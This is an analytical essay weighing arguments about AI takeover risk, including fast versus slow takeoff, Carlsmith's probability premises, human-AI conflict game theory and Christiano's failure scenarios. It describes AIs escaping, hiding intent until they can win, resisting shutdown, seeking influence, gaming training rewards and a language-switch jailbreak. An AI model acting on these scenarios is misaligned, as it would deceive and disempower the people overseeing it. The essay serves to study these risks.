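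The formula also assumes that amounts of intelligence can be multiplied and divided. Bales and colleagues object that it may only be possible to rank levels of intelligence. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, diamond (10) is harder than quartz (7), but it doesn't follow that diamond is 1.43 times as hard. If intelligence is similar, "a proportional gain" has no meaning. Bostrom offers the formula only as a heuristic, but for a long time little else supported the argument. Yudkowsky's technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) quotes a 2010 survey by Anders Sandberg that found "a notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur.

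A fast takeoff magnifies any head start, though it does not by itself put one system ahead, since its rivals may be speeding up too. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. The leader is 19% more capable if ability doubles every two years, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

An AGI might also get ahead by seizing resources. *Why AI may not foom* argues that an AGI equal to all the world's AI researchers combined might improve AI only as fast as they do, and need decades to double its own intelligence. The first such AGI might still quickly monopolize many industries or hack a large share of the computers on the internet, then use the extra computing power to make itself superintelligent. In this scenario, the AGI improves itself after seizing resources, so an intelligence explosion does not explain how it first got ahead.

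### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008 Robin Hanson argued in a series of blog posts that no single AI project was likely to get far ahead of the rest. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects those posts and Yudkowsky's replies.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

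The closest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. The team was years ahead of everyone else and was deliberately running a feedback loop, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation is that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones to be effective, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

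Hanson then listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. When life began, one form seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals, whereas the winners in farming and industry had much smaller leads. He attributes the change mainly to leaks of information, since the more competitors learn about one another's work, the more they copy the best of it.

Yudkowsky accepted the conditions on the list and added some of his own. The most important is what he calls recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thinks this helps explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. A better mouse did not make Engelbart's engineers smarter, but a better AI would be a better engineer. Yudkowsky also argued that AI projects with different values have less reason to share their discoveries than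 Engelbart had to share the mouse with fellow scientists, and that an AI that seized poorly defended computers could keep other AIs from using them. Hanson answered that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams of toolmakers.

Hanson has the stronger historical argument, because Engelbart's loop was real and did not lead to runaway improvement. Yudkowsky gives a good reason why the precedent might not apply to AI, but it doesn't establish how large the difference would be. The strength of Hanson's point about leaks depends on the speed of takeoff. If copying an advance takes six months, leaks will keep rivals close behind a leader whose ability doubles every two years, but will barely help them keep up with one whose ability doubles every month. Hanson expects the slower case because he thinks progress requires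 many small insights.

Even if he is right, his argument rules out only a single runaway project. Many AI systems could still advance together, copying one another's improvements, and as a group leave people behind. Conversely, a single dominant AI need not have hostile goals. Yudkowsky said during the debate that a mind more powerful than any other might never kill anyone or tell anyone what to do.

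### From a lead to a takeover

To illustrate the domination premise, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that solves the protein folding problem, has the molecules it designs made and shipped by courier, and uses them to start building molecular machines. This might take about a week, during which a mind running a million times faster than a human one would do about 19,000 years of thinking. Yudkowsky said he was making the scenario up. He wanted to show that a capable planner combines whatever abilities it has and tries another path when one is blocked.

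The AI never designs a better AI in this story, but it must be extremely able at the start, and the biology must work. Commenting on the forum LessWrong as Clara, Collier reported that the biologists she had asked were very skeptical. They thought this kind of engineering would require many rounds of experiments, which take a long time to set up. If they are right, the AI's plan has a serious problem that an intelligence explosion would not solve.

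Yudkowsky's favorite example of a decisive lead is the human species. Humans were only slightly ahead of chimpanzees in evolutionary terms, yet they ended up with all the technology. Each generation built on the tools and knowledge of the last, but humans never redesigned their own brains. The example therefore supports the claim that a lead in intelligence can become domination without an intelligence explosion. It doesn't support the idea that this can happen in a week, because the process took many thousands of years.

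The one-attempt premise makes two claims. The weaker one is that people cannot undo a successful takeover, which is true by definition. The stronger one is that people will not learn enough from the failures of earlier, less capable systems to prevent a takeover, which requires a large gap between those systems and the first one capable of it. Yudkowsky connected the premise to such a gap in 2008, when he wrote that someone must get friendly AI right on the first try if the outcome depends on whichever mind first crosses a key threshold. He allowed that if no single AI could do catastrophic damage worldwide, researchers could learn from one another's successes and legislation might help.

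He still preferred to prepare for a sharp jump. He argued that plans that assume slow growth fail catastrophically if a jump comes, while plans made for a jump should leave people no worse off if it never does. That is a reasonable argument for caution, but not evidence that a jump will happen.

### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the argument is invalid because it uses "intelligence" in two senses, an objection that doesn't depend on how fast AI improves. They reduce the argument to two premises. The first, the "singularity claim", is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The singularity claim requires general intelligence,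 the human kind but more of it. The claim about goals requires instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to a given end.

Müller and Cannon use the example of a vastly improved Go program. Writers on AI risk imagine it realizing that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances, but not that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this distinction arbitrary. Today's superhuman Go programs pose no threat to humanity, because they process only the game. A program that could reason about things outside the game, such as power supplies and human opponents, should also, they argue, be able to question its goal.

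The mathematician Olle Häggström replied that an AI can question its goal and then keep it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, uses the standard example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and is asked to consider preserving ecosystems instead. It would judge both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to, so it will nearly always decide not to switch. Häggström allows for odd exceptions. The AI would change its goal if a much stronger AI threatened to destroy it and every paperclip in reach unless it did, and promised a mountain of paperclips if it agreed, but it would still be doing so for the sake of paperclips. On this account, both premises need only instrumental intelligence.

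He concedes that he assumes goals can be stable in this way. The assumption could fail if three contested philosophical claims were all true: there are objective moral facts, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and whoever knows them must act on them. Even then, people would be safe only if the true morality favored keeping them alive. Bales and colleagues also reply, more simply, that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination.

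The replies seem to me stronger than the objection.

Müller and Cannon's argument works only if reflection reliably leads capable minds away from dangerous goals, and their evidence is that humans sometimes revise their goals. They do show that a definition of instrumental reasoning cannot establish what goals generally intelligent machines will have.

Despite its name, their singularity claim does not require an intelligence explosion. The claim is that superintelligence, whatever produces it, is a realistic prospect and would be beyond control. Their objection is about motives, so it applies equally to slow and fast takeoffs. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage without any singularity.

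### Power-seeking and the singularity as two arguments

Bales and colleagues separate two arguments that Yudkowsky and Bostrom combined. According to the power-seeking argument, AI systems might seek power, obtain it and cause a catastrophe, and people might deploy such systems anyway. According to the singularity argument, rapid recursive improvement will follow once AI can contribute to AI research. Power-seeking could cause the intelligence explosion if a power-seeking AI started improving itself. The explosion could also come first, if human developers started the process and ended up with a superintelligence that seeks power.

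AI systems could gain power in three ways. One system might be far more capable than any human. Cheap copying might produce so many capable systems that they could seize power by cooperating. Or people might hand power over, as a military might by letting AI control its drones. An intelligence explosion would matter most for the first of these. Strong evidence that AI research is running into diminishing returns would therefore weaken the singularity argument but leave much of the power-seeking argument intact. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) also makes its argument in six premises, none of which mentions an explosion.

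The separation also shows that the classic argument has no premise about why anyone would deploy a dangerous system. Bales and colleagues suggest several reasons: some people will not take the danger seriously, companies and governments will be racing one another, and a system might appear safe until its release. All of this could happen whether progress is fast or slow. They consider both arguments unsettled and think neither the singularity's proponents nor its critics have made a fully convincing case.

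### The dispute over the 2025 book

Yudkowsky returned to the argument with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In her review, Collier argued that the book's case depends on a fast takeoff, but that the book gives the idea only two sentences in the introduction and never defends it. The book insists that humanity gets only one shot at aligning a superintelligence. Collier argues that this makes sense only if existing AIs are too different from a superintelligence for us to learn anything about it from them. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, people should get more than one shot.

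The institute's history gives her some support. Yudkowsky and colleagues once described its aim as reducing "the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion". But Yudkowsky, responding to an earlier version of the review, denied that his arguments depend on a fast takeoff.

In the book's own story, a company called Galvanic leaves an AI named Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable finds a way around its trained resistance to escaping, gets out, and carries out a plan to take over the world. The story does not need years of AI progress to be compressed into months before the escape. Defenders of the book on LessWrong pointed out that Sable's new strength comes from three technical advances by human engineers, one of which lets it reason in long lists of numbers instead of English. According to the book, AI models had shown thoughts like Sable's about avoiding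 retraining as far back as 2024. The story does contain some self-improvement, since Sable realizes that it can update its own weights to gain skills.

The defenders are right on this point, and Collier largely conceded it. She wrote in the same discussion that she had chosen the most extreme formulation and that it was inaccurate. She kept a narrower claim, that the scenario needs a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and earlier systems. In the story, Sable can suddenly do what no earlier model could, and safeguards that had always worked fail. One defender answered that Sable differs from its predecessors only in degree, and that someone describing the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 could also list about three big advances. The defender also expected reality to be a bit more continuous than the story.

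The main disagreement is over whether gradual progress gives people more than one attempt. The book's defenders say a weaker AGI's failed takeover might teach people something but would not give anyone experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. Collier replies that there is no particular level of intelligence at which a system becomes able to take over the world. She expects a wide range of ability in which AIs exceed human experts but still could not take over alone, and she thinks much depends on how people respond while AIs are in that range.

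Her narrower claim has a weakness, because safeguards can fail without any jump in ability. One commenter imagined a humorless overseer monitoring a model that begins to use sarcasm. The model is no more capable than before, but its words no longer mean what the overseer thinks they mean. The book reports that companies trained their models in English in late 2022 to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users still found that asking in Portuguese helped them get around the refusals. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares makes a related argument from evolution. Humans evolved to like food that helped them survive, and technology later turned a small difference between what is tasty and what is healthy into a large one. That change took generations, which suggests that gradual change can also defeat a training process. But it also gave people time to notice the problem,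 and humanity has survived it.

These examples make it likely that some safeguards will fail, but they do not show that every safeguard must fail at the first system strong enough to exploit it. To justify the book's title, Yudkowsky and Soares need that stronger conclusion, which requires either a large discontinuity or some other reason why nothing people learn from weaker systems will be enough. The book's contrast between "deep capabilities" and "shallow tricks" only assumes such a reason. Collier argues only that people might be fine if progress is gradual, and she says she would agree that building superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 99% therefore needs to answer her criticism, but an estimate of 10% or 30% can stay the same even if she is right.

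## State the risk from human-level systems without an explosion

An estimate of 10% or 30% still needs an argument behind it, and anyone who rules out an intelligence explosion has to replace the part of the classic argument that relied on one. Krakovna (2015), a machine learning researcher, made an early attempt in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*. She thought an explosion relatively likely, but she would expect general AI to pose an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, even if she knew an explosion was impossible. She regretted that people kept reducing AI safety to this one scenario. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) still included an explosion in its outline of how an AI might go rogue.

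Without an intelligence explosion, progress might stop near human ability or continue at an ordinary pace until AI is far beyond it. Krakovna mostly had continued progress in mind. It is harder to argue that AI could take over if progress stops near human ability, because the machines would never be much more intelligent than people.

### Krakovna's six reasons

1. Researchers, companies and governments have incentives to make AI as powerful as possible, as quickly as possible, and human intelligence is probably not the ceiling.
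2. Advanced systems will tend to protect themselves and gather resources, whatever their goals (instrumental convergence).
3. Systems do what people asked for, which may not be what people wanted.
4. Common sense and ethics are hard to write into computer code.
5. A system that understands human values perfectly need not adopt them.
6. A system with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of computers, after which shutting it down might be impossible.

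Removing the reasons one at a time shows which ones the argument needs. Without the first, there is no explanation for why anyone would build a dangerous system, because the argument no longer relies on an explosion to produce one. Without the second, bad goals might cause accidents but not a struggle for control. Without the sixth, people could switch the system off at the first sign of trouble.

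The third, fourth and fifth all explain why an AI's goals might be bad, so the argument needs only one of them. A real example supports the third. A program that was supposed to design an oscillator on a circuit board instead built a makeshift radio, which picked up an oscillating signal from nearby computers. This is evidence that programs find solutions nobody intended, but not that those solutions are dangerous.

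The fourth reason has weakened most over time. Krakovna imagined a self-driving car whose instructions mention speed but not pedestrians, a mistake people make when they write values down by hand. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) compares this to a child who draws a face from memory and forgets the nose. Systems that learn faces from examples almost never forget the nose, and Grace suggests that they might learn values about as well. This reply does not answer the fifth reason, which is about adopting values rather than knowing them. The argument therefore depends on reasons 1, 2, 5 and 6, while 3 and 4 only support it.

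Even those four do not show that an AI that escaped could take over. Computer viruses are also hard to eradicate, and none has taken over the world. Krakovna answers that governments and universities react slowly and might not keep up with an AI that took months or even years to reach or pass human ability. That is a believable reason why people might fail to respond, but it doesn't explain how the AI would beat them.

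### Takeover first or explosion first

In the LessWrong post *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, AlexMennen (2017) distinguishes two thresholds. AI can start an intelligence explosion once it is sufficiently better than human researchers at making AI, and it gains a decisive strategic advantage once it is sufficiently better than humanity at steering the world. If AI reaches the second threshold first, a takeover does not require an explosion.

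AlexMennen saw no strong reason to expect AI to learn to make AI before it learned to take over the world, or the reverse, partly because AI was not yet good at programming AI. AI now does a substantial share of Anthropic's research, so that skill seems to be arriving fairly early. This makes it less likely that AI will learn to take over the world first. An explosion might still not come first, since the gains from automated research may be too small to start one.

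According to the post, an AI would exceed human abilities by a smaller margin without an explosion, so a takeover attempt would be more likely to fail. Containment would be worth trying, whereas AlexMennen considers it pretty much hopeless after an explosion. People would also have longer to notice and correct bad goals. Like Ord's reasons, these make a takeover less likely, but not necessarily unlikely.

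### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith estimates the probability that all the premises of his argument are true. The premises concern AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as science, strategy or persuasion, though not necessarily at everything. Each probability below assumes the earlier premises are true.

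| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070, building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do damage on the scale of $1 trillion or more | 65% | 13.5% |
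| 5. This power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Although no premise mentions an explosion, the probabilities can depend on one. Carlsmith distinguishes five kinds of dramatic takeoff, including an explosion, and assumes none of them. Takeoff speed hardly matters to premises 2 and 6. A fast takeoff would make premise 1 come true sooner and leave less time for the safety research that bears on premise 3. Speed matters most to premise 5. Carlsmith wrote that, especially in slower scenarios, a trillion dollars of damage (about six Hurricane Katrinas) would not necessarily grow into the loss of everything. His 40% for premise 5 is therefore an average over fast and slow scenarios.

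Progress since 2021 has mainly affected premise 1. With AI already settling open problems in mathematics by the hundred, and more than forty years left until 2070, a probability near 1 is reasonable. The product then becomes

1 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 7.9%.

Setting premise 1 to 1 after five years of startling progress thus raises the total by only about half, because the other premises concern what people and machines do with the technology. Premise 2 arguably deserves an increase too, now that companies run AI agents by the thousand. Setting it to 1 as well gives 9.9%. Carlsmith raised his estimate to "more than 10%" in May 2022. Certainty about premise 1 would not have raised it that much, so he had presumably become more pessimistic about some of the others.

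Premise 5 covers cases both with and without an explosion, so the 7.9% is still not an estimate of the risk without one. Suppose that an explosion has a 50% chance of happening, and that premise 5 has a 55% chance with an explosion and a 25% chance without one, which averages to Carlsmith's 40%. If the other numbers stay the same, the total risk is 10.9% with an explosion and 4.9% without. The split is invented, but it illustrates the adjustment that Carlsmith's figure needs when it is quoted in this debate.

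How much lower the probability of premise 5 should be depends on what people would do with the extra time. Slow progress is likely to produce what Carlsmith calls warning shots, in which weaker systems lie, break out of test environments or grab resources while people can still stop them. He gives three reasons not to rely on these warnings. First, a repair may only hide the problem, since penalizing a system for lying can teach it to tell lies that nobody detects. Second, more capable systems are better at judging when they would get caught, so the warnings may become rarer as the danger grows. Third, people may understand the warnings and carry on regardless, as they did with fossil fuels after scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

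These figures are all imprecise. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. He also warns that long chains of premises can make the total too low, because people hesitate to assign very high probabilities to any single step. As a check, he condensed the argument into three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. Setting the first to 100% gives 7%, close to the 7.9% from the longer version.

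### Winning by numbers

Premise 5 is hard to believe if each AI is only about as capable as a person. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, answers that there could be an enormous number of them. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system will already own enough computers to run a huge number of copies.

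Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces and roughly 6% of the world's working-age population.

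The estimate assumes that human-level AI arrives around 2036 and that each copy can do anything a person can do working remotely from a computer. It is very sensitive to its two inputs, which Karnofsky adapted from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. If training took a tenth as much computing and running a copy took ten times as much, the estimate would fall from 300 million copies to 3 million.

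More recent figures are smaller. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a model could run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Three million copies at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as 150 million people, although experiments and factories would not speed up to match. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology* points out that if these systems arrive early, there will be fewer computers to run them, and so at most tens of millions of AIs. Rapid progress makes Carlsmith's first premise nearly certain, but it also makes the first human-level AIs easier to outnumber.

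Karnofsky replies that 300 million is only a starting point. The AIs could earn money and rent more computers, which might bring their number into the billions. They could also research how to run more copies on the same hardware. He notes that this research could become a feedback loop with explosive growth, so an argument that excludes explosions cannot rely on it. Buying computers avoids this problem, but it takes time, and people would have to keep selling them to the AIs.

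Grace's deeper objection to judging power by headcount is that humans are powerful mainly because they belong to societies that accumulate knowledge, tools and ways of working together. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an ordinary person today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the exceptionally brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. An AI slightly better than a person should not be expected to make more of a difference than he did. It may also lack wages, legal rights and people's trust, and its human opponents will have their own AI tools.

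This is a good objection to a takeover by one human-level AI, but a much weaker one if there are a hundred million, which could form a society themselves. Grace concedes that AIs would probably be better than humans at absorbing recorded knowledge and at coordinating, and that they might take power in the long run. The lack of wages and rights is a more lasting obstacle, although AIs could get around some of it by working through human allies. Karnofsky imagines such allies renting servers and property for the AIs, so that the AIs' base of operations would officially belong to people. In his scenario, the AIs mostly behave well until they have a real chance of winning, much as a population may stay quiet for years before a revolution.

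A large population of AIs would also have to fight on the same side. Karnofsky assumes they would, because he wants to know what would happen if AIs coordinated against people, not whether they would. If different companies and governments had AIs with different goals, some AIs might help people against the others.

AI systems may be less varied than their numbers suggest. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that if one to five companies each run a million copies of their one to three best models, the whole population amounts to about ten minds. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that copies can coordinate without permission.

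But identical copies need not have identical goals. Two copies want the same outcome if both want to help people, or both want to make paperclips, but they may want different outcomes if each wants to finish its own user's task or avoid being shut down itself. Kokotajlo's ten minds are a serious threat only if their goals concern the state of the world rather than what happens to each copy. Carlsmith adds that rivalry among AIs would not necessarily protect people, just as chimpanzees are at the mercy of humans even though no single human institution rules the world.

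### Why each side would attack

Human-level AIs might be numerous enough to fight people, but that does not explain why a fight would start. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to explain why one might. They consider "moderate-power" AIs, which are roughly as capable as humans and have some chance of escaping human control, but would risk a great deal in a war. These AIs are also misaligned, meaning that they pursue goals their makers do not want. Salib and Goldstein leave out AIs so weak that people can reliably control them and AIs so strong that they could reliably overpower everyone.

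Each side can attack the other or ignore it. For humans, attacking includes shutting an AI down, retraining it or bringing it under total control. For AIs, it means anything that stops humans from pursuing their goals. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs ignore** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

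If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by fighting back and nothing by holding off. If humans ignore them, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving humans alone. AIs therefore do better by attacking, whatever humans do, and the same reasoning applies to humans. So both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side also has reason to disable the other permanently, because an opponent that recovers could retaliate.

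Only the order of the payoffs matters. Salib and Goldstein get this order from four assumptions:

- The winner gains resources that the loser would have used.
- Attacks destroy some of what both sides want.
- It is better to attack than to be caught defending.
- A war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack.

A human "attack" in the model requires only ordinary business decisions about an AI that has become able to object. Software companies routinely retire or retrain products that do not do what they want, and the law lets them do the same to an AI they own. If the AI resisted, police and courts would take the owner's side.

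Dependence on human industry would make attacking less attractive to human-level AIs. Suppose a one-sided victory is worth only 2,000 to the AIs, because much of the industry they rely on would stop. They would then prefer peace, as long as humans kept it too. But humans would still gain by attacking, and AIs that foresaw this would fight back, since fighting back is worth 1,000 to them and submitting is worth nothing. Dependence keeps people safe in this model only if it makes resistance so hopeless that the AIs would rather submit, in which case they are weak systems that people can control.

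An AI's dependence on human workers may also shrink. Carlsmith thinks much more of the world's infrastructure may be automated by the time such systems exist. An AI could also take over while it still needed people to run the power stations, by paying, persuading or threatening them into working for it. An AI that needs human industry has a good reason to wait before attempting a takeover, so its good behavior in the meantime is weak evidence about its goals.

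Threatening AIs with punishment would not change the game, because a misaligned AI already expects its owner to shut it down. A legal right not to be deleted might seem more promising. In Salib and Goldstein's version, humans may still exploit AIs but must treat them better, so an AI that obeys gets a payoff of 1,500 instead of 0, and its human owners get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, which would get it 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone.

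This peace breaks down if the numbers change slightly. Suppose a one-sided attack in the original game is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. To keep the peace, AIs would need more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000, but they have only 3,999 to divide. Humans would also struggle to convince AIs that humans will respect the right in the future.

Salib and Goldstein instead propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. People could then give AIs computing power in return for, say, a cure for a disease. Trade creates value, whereas a right not to be deleted mostly shifts value from one side to the other. If many years of trade added 2,500 to each side's payoff from peace, each would get 5,500, more than the 5,000 it would get from a surprise attack. AIs with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter them.

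Trade makes peace possible in this simple game but doesn't guarantee it, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking. The proposal also requires people to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs better than humans at everything could still gain by concentrating on their most valuable work and leaving the rest to people. Cheap copying weakens this argument, because an AI has little reason to hire a person if it can run another copy for less than the person's wage.

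### Bargaining instead of fighting

Most conflicts between people do not end in war, usually because the two sides can make a deal, an option the table leaves out. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), adds this option with a standard model from international relations. Two sides are dividing resources worth 1 in total. If each has a 50% chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of the resources, fighting is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each of them. Any division that gives both sides more than 0.4 is therefore better for both than war. In this model, war requires both conflicting goals and something that prevents a deal.

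The two sides might disagree about their chances of winning a war. If AIs put their chance at 70% and humans put their own at 60%, AIs will demand at least 0.56 of the total and humans at least 0.48. These demands add up to 1.04, so no split can satisfy both. Goldstein thinks disagreement is especially likely between humans and AIs. Benchmark scores cannot be converted into a chance of victory, there is no past war of this kind to learn from, and people who regard AIs as docile tools may consider their own victory certain.

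A deal can also fail because one side is getting stronger. Suppose humans and AIs have resources worth 1 to divide this year and again next year, and a war this year would leave the winner with 80% of the total. Humans have a 90% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance next year. Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.44 to them. If they wait, AIs need to offer them only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 next year, so a fair deal would have to give humans 1.36 this year, when only 1 is available. Humans therefore do better by attacking now, and AIs that expect this have reason to strike first. If humans' chance of winning falls only from 70% to 30%, AIs would have to give them 0.88 this year, so a deal is possible.

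The size of the shift therefore matters, and the absence of an explosion helps most here. Goldstein lists three possible causes of a shift: larger training runs, abilities that appear suddenly as models grow, and recursive self-improvement. Only the third is a feedback loop, so a dangerous shift could happen without an explosion. But gradual shifts leave more room for bargaining than sudden ones, so Goldstein recommends capping increases in AI capabilities. Some disputes would remain difficult at any speed. For example, agreeing to let people keep an off switch would weaken AIs in every later negotiation.

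A war would also not necessarily end in a takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that separate explanations are needed for why the damage would be severe, why attempts to stop it would fail and why people could never recover. Game theory gives reasons why human-level AIs and people might fight, but whether people would permanently lose depends on how many AIs there are, whether they stay united and how much they still need human industry. AIs could also gain control without a fight, through gradual disempowerment, if people kept handing them decisions until people could no longer take those decisions back.

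## Include the slow ways of losing control

Such a handover can happen without an attack or a single system in charge, so an estimate based only on takeover attempts would miss it. The best-known accounts of this kind of failure come from Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. For years he was the leading defender of the idea that AI would take off gradually, but in September 2026 he warned that people might lose control of AI very soon. His reasons affect how much weight the slow scenarios should get.

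### How slow a slow takeoff would be

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* revived some of Hanson's arguments against a sudden jump and added new ones. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The world economy now grows at roughly 3% a year and needs more than twenty years to double, so even a slow takeoff would be far faster than anything in economic history.

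Christiano argued that a worse version of a machine is usually easier to build than the machine itself, so it tends to come first. He also argued that an AI slightly worse than AGI would change the world nearly as much, so the economy should be in upheaval before anyone builds a system that could dominate everyone else. He thought the best counterexample was the lead that humans gained over chimpanzees. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas engineers will be trying to make every AI system useful.

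Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that smooth progress in the technology can still produce abrupt changes in behavior. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does has good reason to wait, then attack once it can hide everything. If he is right, people could have years of experience with weaker systems and still be surprised.

The difference between a slow and a fast takeoff is also smaller than it sounds. A reply to the post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* gives a simple example. Suppose people produce 100 units a year, AI output triples every year, and total output is the sum of the two. When AI output reaches 100, the total is 200, and a year later it is 400, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced about 1 unit and the total was 101. With a little ordinary growth in human output, the economy also doubled over those four years, so the takeoff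 just counts as slow. If AI output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling begins when AI produces only 50 units. The total has risen by only about half in the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast.

In the reply, which appears to be his own, Christiano raises his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, with nearly all of it close to this borderline. A forecaster can therefore switch from "slow" to "fast" without expecting the years before AGI to look very different.

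### A whimper and a bang

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways people might lose control after AI has spread through the economy: "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang".

The whimper scenario starts from the fact that some goals are easier to measure than others. Trial and error can find ways to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it is not much use for helping him work out whether he *should*, because nobody can quickly check the result. Machine learning is a very powerful form of trial and error, so it widens the gap between how well we can pursue the two kinds of goal. For example, AI systems would keep getting better at reducing the number of reported crimes, and one way to do that is to discourage people from reporting them.

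At first people would notice such problems and choose better measures. As the economy grew more complicated, they would have to automate that job too, using systems that also pursued something measurable. Eventually any large attempt at repair would have to contend with millions of systems working toward their own simple targets. People might never all agree that things had gone wrong. They really would be getting richer for a while, and a country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

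The bang involves systems that seek influence. Training tries out a huge number of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will also score well, because good performance gets it deployed and trusted. Its makers therefore can't use high scores to tell it apart from a system that shares their goals.

Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he thought they were very plausible by default. Instrumental convergence was one reason for concern. But training changes systems gradually, so it might produce ones with roughly the intended goals before any are clever enough to scheme. Because this is a question about how training works, experiments on real models are a better guide than further argument.

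Influence-seeking systems would behave well as long as doing so benefited them. Their incentives would change once society could no longer recover from widespread, simultaneous automation failures. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a cascade in which one system after another stopped doing its job. People have recovered from disasters before, but after this one they would still face capable systems that they could not remove. Control could also be lost quietly. Military leaders might issue an order and find that nothing happens, and their attempts to respond might fail in the same way.

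Christiano later said, in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, that humans would eventually be unable to reverse these changes because almost everyone doing anything in the world would oppose it, and most of that "everyone" would be AI systems. In the 2023 talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he thought the most likely dangerous world was one in which very few humans understood the most important fields. People in that world could have the legal right to overrule their AI systems without knowing when to use it.

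### The 2026 warning

Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes Christiano as a longtime believer in a relatively gradual takeoff, but his recent warning is about a fast one. His *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* (2026) gives two reasons for expecting a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

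The first is recursive self-improvement. Once AI can do all AI research, he thinks, the feedback might be strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. Six months could then bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He thinks full automation could take from several months to several years. The second is that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could teach the agents to undermine human control and hide the evidence.

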